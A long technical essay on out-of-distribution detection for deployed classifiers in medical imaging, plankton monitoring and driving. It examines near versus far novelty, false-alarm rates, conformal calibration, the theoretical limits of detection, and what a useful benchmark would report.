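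Holding out one disease from a collection made at the same hospitals with the same scanners would separate the two explanations. It would also be closer to the case of a patient with an unlisted condition who comes in for a routine scan. An earlier competition, the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, included both unseen conditions and artificial changes to scans. Gutbrod and colleagues report that performance there varied so much between types of anomaly that no method was ready for clinical use.

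A hospital often doesn't need to detect a new scanner from the image, because the file usually records which device made it. Anthony and colleagues point out that this information doesn't show whether there is ink or another object in the picture, so a detector has to find those from the image itself. A hospital could check the file for a change of scanner and choose its novelty detector by how well it finds things the file doesn't record.

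Medical systems can encounter smoke in the operating room. MSP scored only 32% on the smoky PhaKIR frames, so it usually rated them as more familiar than clear ones. Accepting a frame with medium smoke can be reasonable, because people can still make out the instrument and the classifier may be right. Heavy smoke hides the instrument, and a system that relies on MSP would have little warning that the view is getting worse.

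### Plankton and bubbles

Marine biologists use underwater cameras to monitor plankton, and their classifiers receive many images of things that don't belong to any class they were trained on. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from images taken in Daya Bay, near Shenzhen. It divides the 92 categories into 54 known classes, 26 near classes of other plankton, and 12 far classes such as bubbles, particles and body fragments. All the images come from the same collection, so a detector can't spot the unfamiliar classes by recognising a different camera.

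A second far group contains digits, textures and ordinary photographs from the usual benchmarks. The table shows AUROC for five of the 22 detectors.

| Detector | Other plankton (near) | Bubbles and particles (far) | Unrelated images (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96.3 | 97.6 | 99.97 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.4 | 96.7 | 99.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.9 | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| MSP | 94.4 | 93.5 | 87.6 |
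| Energy | 94.7 | 87.5 | 94.1 |

Near novelty was not much harder to detect here, and 16 of the 22 detectors scored higher on the other plankton than on the bubbles and particles. One reason may be that the network has to learn detailed features to tell 54 known classes apart. The near classes may also be easier than their name suggests. Han and colleagues chose them partly because they are less common or less important to monitor, so not all of them closely resemble a known class.

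The scores are somewhat optimistic. Han and colleagues trained nine networks and reported each detector's result on the network where it did best, choosing separately for the near and far tests. The near and far figures for MSP, for example, come from different networks. A monitoring station would have to choose one network in advance, and its detector might do worse on both near and far inputs.

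ViM still misses many novel inputs despite its high scores. With thresholds that accept 95% of known plankton, it accepted 23% of unlisted plankton and 14% of bubbles and particles. Which error matters more depends on how often each kind of image appears. If a camera recorded 100 images of unlisted plankton and 2,000 of bubbles and particles, the detector would wrongly accept 23 of the plankton images and about 276 of the others. Most of the misses would be far novelty, even though the detector rejects a larger share of it.

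Han and colleagues say this imbalance is typical. In real use, they write, valuable plankton images are rare and "noise images constitute the vast majority". They give no count, but they directly describe what one kind of deployed system receives, and their description contradicts the idea that such systems mostly meet novel inputs close to their training data.

### How much real novelty is near

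Nobody appears to have measured how much of the unfamiliar input to deployed systems is near novelty and how much is far. The argument that most of it is near starts, reasonably, from the fact that a camera on a car or a microscope records only certain kinds of scene, so the handwritten digits and house numbers used in many benchmarks will hardly ever turn up as novel inputs. However, the unfamiliar inputs that do turn up could still be far from the training data.

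Some unfamiliar things that driving systems meet are very different from the classes they were trained on, and road debris is the clearest example. Nekrasov and colleagues cite an estimate by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, with about 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths. A mattress or a ladder on a motorway is very different from a car or a pedestrian. Animals can be equally far from the training classes, and smoke, floodwater and a covered lens aren't new objects.

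Whether an input counts as near novelty also depends on the system's known classes. A zebra is near novelty for a network trained to recognize horses, but not for one trained only on traffic. An articulated bus could be near novelty for a system with a narrow class for ordinary buses, but it would fall within a known class if the system had a single class for all large vehicles. Two companies could therefore encounter the same things on the same streets and report different proportions of near novelty.

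The evidence suggests that deployed systems rarely meet the most artificial kinds of far novelty, so high scores on digits and textures are weak evidence of their safety. Near novelty is plausibly common for a nature app or a diagnostic classifier, because new species and diseases resemble old ones. In driving, the documented problems come mostly from debris and from familiar things in unusual forms. For plankton cameras, they come mostly from bubbles and particles.

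A company couldn't work out what share of its system's novel inputs are near ones by counting alarms, because the detector is more likely to miss near inputs. Suppose a system meets equal numbers of near and far novel inputs, and its detector misses 60% of the near ones and 10% of the far ones. Near inputs would then account for only 31% of the correct alarms, although they make up 50% of the novel inputs. Benchmarks can't provide the real-world proportions either. In OpenMIBOOD, the average test set of changed or novel images is between 3 and 59 times as large as the set of known images, although Gutbrod and colleagues expect clinics to see mostly known ones.

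To count unfamiliar inputs properly, people would need to label a random sample of the system's inputs, including those that raised no alarm. They would have to record changed views of known classes and unusual arrangements separately from new classes. The sample would have to be large, because if one frame in 10,000 shows something unfamiliar, finding 100 examples would take about a million frames. A company could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from frames with high novelty scores and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards, as long as it also checked enough frames with low scores.

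## What benchmark scores mean at the alarm rates a system can tolerate

A threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs raises too many false alarms for a system that runs continuously. A camera that takes ten frames a second and sees only known inputs would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it averages the catch rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. The rates such a system might tolerate, 0.1% or less, make up only a thousandth of that range.

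In the earlier example with two normal curves, novel scores lie $d$ standard deviations above known ones. A shift of $d = 2.5$ gives an AUROC of 96%, about what ASH reaches on the far sets for ImageNet-1K. A shift of $d = 1$ gives 76%, which is MSP's score on the near sets for ImageNet-1K. If $z_f$ is the threshold that a share $f$ of known scores exceeds, the detector catches a share $1-\Phi(z_f-d)$ of novel inputs.

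| False-alarm rate | Average time between false alarms | Far inputs caught ($d=2.5$) | Near inputs caught ($d=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 seconds | 80% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 seconds | 28% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 36,000 | 1 hour | 6.3% | 0.12% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate reduces detection proportionally more for near inputs than for far ones. The detector catches far inputs about three times as often as near ones at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 15 times as often at one false alarm per thousand frames.

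These figures depend on the tails of the curves, where real scores are least likely to be normal. Doubling the spread of the novel scores in the far case lowers the AUROC to 87%, as before, but raises the catch rate at one false alarm per thousand from 28% to 38%, so the detector with the worse AUROC is the better one to install at that alarm rate. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue that the usual measures take too little account of the threshold, and propose a new one that penalises poor separation between known and novel scores. A developer would still need the catch rate at the threshold the system uses.

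### When novelty is rare

Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are novel, $t$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

If one frame in 10,000 is novel and the detector raises one false alarm per thousand known frames, about 2.7% of alarms are genuine when the novel frames are far from the training data, and 0.2% when they are close to it. Tightening the threshold to one false alarm an hour raises these shares to 18% and 0.4%, but the detector then misses nearly every novel frame.

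Benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of novel inputs than this. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which introduced outlier exposure, used one novel input for every five known ones. In that mixture, 98% of the alarms in the far case would be genuine. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much more common than the other. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account the proportions of the two groups, but only those in the test set.

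The ranking of detectors can also reverse when the inputs they are meant to catch are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images and calculates how they would perform if 1% of images were synthetic. For one individual detector, 57% of alarms would be correct. For an ensemble of several detectors, 13% would be correct, because its false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

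Whether a system can tolerate mostly false alarms depends on what it does with them. A car can't brake 36 times for every real obstacle, but a company choosing frames for people to label might find the same detector useful. A flagged frame is about 270 times as likely to be novel as a random one in the far case, and 18 times as likely in the near case.

### Measured results

Few papers report catch rates at strict thresholds. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) reports them for a monitor of driving data, which caught 52.9% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate and 23.4% at 1%. The catch rates would be similar if the scores of ordinary and anomalous inputs followed two normal curves of equal width, centered 1.6 or 1.7 standard deviations apart. With those curves, the catch rate at one false alarm per thousand ordinary inputs would be roughly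 7% to 9%. The paper concludes that the monitor works within a strict alarm budget, but a 1% rate would be far from strict for a system that checks ten inputs a second, because it would produce a false alarm about every ten seconds.

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested pretrained networks on surveillance video without adapting them, scoring each frame by its distance from footage of normal activity. The anomalies included bicycles and carts on a footpath. When the normal footage came from the same dataset as the test footage, AUROC averaged 70%. At the threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames. If the scores of normal and anomalous frames followed Gaussian curves of equal width, an AUROC of 70% would give about 25,000. The simple model therefore fits reasonably well here, although such a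 loose threshold doesn't test the tails.

With normal footage from a different dataset, the average AUROC was 49.9%, no better than guessing. DINOv2 did best of the four networks on familiar scenes and worst on unfamiliar ones. These results show that an AUROC measured on one camera may be a poor guide to performance on another. Rashidi used a deliberately simple detector, so the results don't establish how well the best video systems would do.

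### Many frames of one object

A car usually sees an object for several seconds, so the detector doesn't have to flag it as unfamiliar in the first frame. If the detector has a 1.8% chance per frame of flagging an unfamiliar object that resembles its training data, and the frames are independent, it would flag the object at least once in 50 frames about 60% of the time. It would also raise at least one false alarm in 50 frames of ordinary scenery about 5% of the time.

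Averaging the scores over the 50 frames uses the evidence better. Suppose the scores of any two frames of the same scene have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $n$ scores then separates novel from known scenes by

$$d_n=\frac{d}{\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/n}}$$

standard deviations. With $d=1$ and independent frames, the detector would catch practically every near object while raising a false alarm in only one five-second window per thousand. With a correlation of 0.5, it would catch 4.6% of near objects, and with 0.9 it would catch 2.1%. More frames would hardly help, because $d_n$ can never exceed $d/\sqrt{\rho}$.

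Errors on successive frames are likely to be highly correlated, because the same network is processing the same object. If the object's features overlap with those of a known class, like the dogs that Li and colleagues found among the cats, the network tends to mistake it for that class again. A new viewpoint can help if it reveals a part that the network detects as unusual.

Extra lidar frames helped only slightly in one test. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether a car's object detector has missed a road user in a corridor ahead. The monitor detects failures rather than novel inputs, but the statistical problem is the same. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 68.6% to 70.4%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, the false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 76%.

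A version of the monitor also predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as current ones (68.7% against 69.2%). Yatbaz and colleagues say that persistent errors may contribute to this, as one would expect if a detector that misses an object keeps missing it.

Video calls for different measures from single images. Maag, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval*, ask a system to find an unfamiliar object on the street as early as possible and then track it for as long as possible. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) weighs the delay before an alarm against the average time between false alarms. An engineer can compare the delay directly with a braking distance, and the time between false alarms with how often a driver will tolerate one.

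*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a method called CUSUM, which adds up evidence of a change frame by frame and resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative. If frames were independent, with $d=1$ and one false alarm an hour, the detection delay would be about 21 frames, or two seconds, by a standard approximation, and CUSUM would nearly solve the problem of near novelty.

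Both trajectory papers monitor the error in a vehicle's predicted path. This provides fresh evidence because the car can check each prediction moments later, when it detects where the vehicle went. Monitoring this error suits the mispredicted bus and towed pickup in the recall reports better than it suits a new class of object, because the car never receives the object's true label on the road.

### What calibration can guarantee

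Conformal calibration turns the usual practice of setting a threshold from known images into a guarantee about false alarms. It needs $n$ known images that played no part in training. For a new image $x$, it counts the calibration images that score at least as high:

$$\hat u(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:S(x_i)\ge S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The system raises an alarm when $\hat u(x)\le\alpha$. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, however poor the score is. The smallest possible value of $\hat u$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 calibration images. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, reports that its five calibration runs on a real robot were too few to set a 10% threshold. With five runs, the smallest possible value of $\hat u$ is 1/6, which is above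 10%.

In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that this guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has just one. With 999 calibration images and $\alpha$ at 0.001, about one calibration set in seven gives an actual false-alarm rate more than twice the target. With 10,000 images, the actual rate usually lies between 0.5 and 1.7 per thousand. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the theory with 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each. At a target of 10%, the actual rates varied almost exactly as predicted.

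Bates and colleagues give a correction that makes the guarantee hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, say 90%, but the detector then catches fewer novel inputs. They also show how to limit the share of alarms that are false by applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to a batch of images. This takes many calibration images when novel inputs are rare. To flag a single novel frame among 10,000 while keeping the expected share of alarms that are false to 10%, the frame's $\hat u$ would have to be at most 0.00001, which takes about 100,000 calibration images. At that threshold, the detector in the two-curve example catches 3.9% of far inputs and 0.06% of near ones.

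All of these guarantees assume that conditions stay the same. In simulation, the robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* raised false alarms on 8% to 9% of successful runs, close to its target, but on 19% to 37% under what the paper calls compound drift. A car could have a similar problem, because 10,000 frames from one afternoon's drive may show only a few hundred different scenes, none of them in the dark, and so contain much less information than 10,000 independent pictures.

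A conformal guarantee limits how often a detector flags known images, but it doesn't ensure that the detector catches novel ones. A detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy the guarantee and would flag novel images at the same rate as known ones. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) makes the same distinction for its own calibrated detector, where a poorer model of the known data leads to more misses but not to more false alarms.

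### The limit set by overlap

There is a simple upper limit on catches, which applies even to a detector trained on the right novel examples. Let $P$ be the distribution of known images and $Q$ the distribution of novel ones, with densities $p$ and $q$, and let $A$ be the set of images that raise an alarm. Then

$$Q(A)-P(A)\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\int|p-q|$$

The left side is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. The right side is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For the two normal curves it equals $2\Phi(d/2)-1$, or 79% in the far case and 38% in the near case. So with $d=1$ and one false alarm per thousand, no rule based on the score can catch more than about 38% of near inputs. The actual catch rate, 1.8%, is much lower because the limit is loose at strict thresholds.

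The same limit applies to a network's features, and processing a picture cannot increase the distance. If a network gives fur seals and sea lions the same features, the distance between the features is zero, however different the photographs are. A detector that used those features and allowed one false alarm per thousand sea lions would catch only one fur seal per thousand.

### When detection can be learned

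The limit above takes $Q$ as given, but a developer doesn't know $Q$ in advance. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a learner can succeed after seeing only known data. They call detection learnable if the learner's error approaches the lowest its family of rules allows as the training set grows, for every permitted pair of known and novel distributions. One necessary condition is

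$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every novel share $\alpha$ below 1. Here $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are a rule's errors on known and novel inputs, and $R_\alpha$ is their weighted average. The condition means that getting the best result on known inputs must not require a sacrifice on novel ones. Accepting every input avoids all false alarms, and rejecting every input avoids all misses. If the two distributions overlap, no single rule can do both, so detection isn't learnable.

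Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even without overlap. It applies to families of rules with limited flexibility, as long as some rule in the family can accept infinitely many inputs. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the data don't show whether a gap belongs to the known classes or to something new.

They also found that, for fully connected networks and distributions that don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the number of possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 362,000 digits. A learner could in principle memorise the known pictures and reject everything else, but this wouldn't help with any realistic amount of data.

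If the known data can follow only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable exactly when each distribution has a single rule that does nearly as well as possible on both the known data and every kind of novelty that might accompany it. A developer therefore has to restrict what the novelty can be. Fang and colleagues conclude that far novelty can be learnable, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to AUROC and again find that detection is impossible without such restrictions.

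Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, where they let the amount of training data depend on the distributions involved. A lack of overlap between known and novel inputs still isn't enough to make detection learnable, but a gap of known size is. If every novel input lies more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible known one, a learner can accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as training examples cover the space of known inputs. Smooth probability densities can also make detection learnable without a gap.

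The rule with the gap is close to a nearest-neighbour detector, and it explains mathematically why far novelty is easier to detect. There may be no gap between fur seals and sea lions in a network's features. The theorems don't give a particular detector's catch rate on a particular road, so someone still has to measure it.

### What a useful test would report

An evaluation should first report the catch rate at a false-alarm rate the system can tolerate, with the false-alarm rate stated as alarms per hour or per thousand items. Measuring that rate takes many known inputs. In OpenOOD's test with 45,000 known ImageNet pictures, a rate of one false alarm per thousand would produce about 45 false alarms, enough for a rough estimate, while 1,000 pictures would produce only about one, which is too few. The known inputs should also include conditions the system will encounter, such as night, rain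 and worn lenses.

Benchmarks should report a separate catch rate for each novel class and show the worst class beside the average. The best detector on NINCO missed 27.5% of images in an average class but 98% of the fur seals. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compares detectors across 17 domains and finds that the average and the worst case favour different ones. Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average error but a worst case of 96%, on ImageNet, while NegLabel had the best worst case. The worst score among many classes is partly due to chance, so testers should check that class again with new images. Estimates from small classes are also very uncertain. A detector that catches none of 91 images could still have a true catch rate of about 3%.

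The novel classes should be things found in the system's own surroundings and photographed with its own cameras. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) show how this can work in food sorting. They photographed 444 classes of small objects with a prototype sorting machine almost identical to those in use. In one task, the known classes are 12 breeds of wheat, the near novelties are other foods, and the far novelties are materials such as glass and stones. They ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine in between, which largely avoids the contamination found in web pictures. This approach is better suited to a factory, where someone can buy a sack of each material, than to a public road.

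Testers should also keep whole sources of novel images away from anyone tuning the detector. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, a linear classifier trained to separate CIFAR-100 features from novel ones reached an AUROC of 94.5% on new images from the novel datasets it had trained on. On a novel dataset it hadn't seen, it reached 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a score with nothing to tune. On ImageNet the drop was smaller, from 98.9% to 91.7%, and the classifier still beat the untuned score by 2.5 points. Choosing a single setting on a separate validation set, as OpenOOD allows, did not inflate the results.

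Finally, testers should state how much harm each miss would do, because catch rates treat all novel objects alike. Mistaking a doughnut for a bagel rarely matters. A car may still stop if it misclassifies a chair on the road as a vehicle, but may not if it misclassifies the chair as a shadow. An alarm is worth raising when the chance that it is genuine, multiplied by the harm from a miss, exceeds the chance that it is false, multiplied by the harm from a false alarm. With one novel frame in 10,000 and one false alarm per thousand frames, responding to the alarms is worthwhile on average only if a miss does more than about 36 times as much harm as a false alarm in the far case, or about 550 times as much in the near case.

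Even a test like this covers only the classes someone thought to hold out. A labelled sample from a running system can indicate how common objects from other classes are. If 40 of the 200 unfamiliar objects in the sample belong to classes that appeared only once, the Good-Turing estimate is that about a fifth of future unfamiliar objects will belong to classes not in the sample. The detector's catch rate on that fifth would still be unknown.
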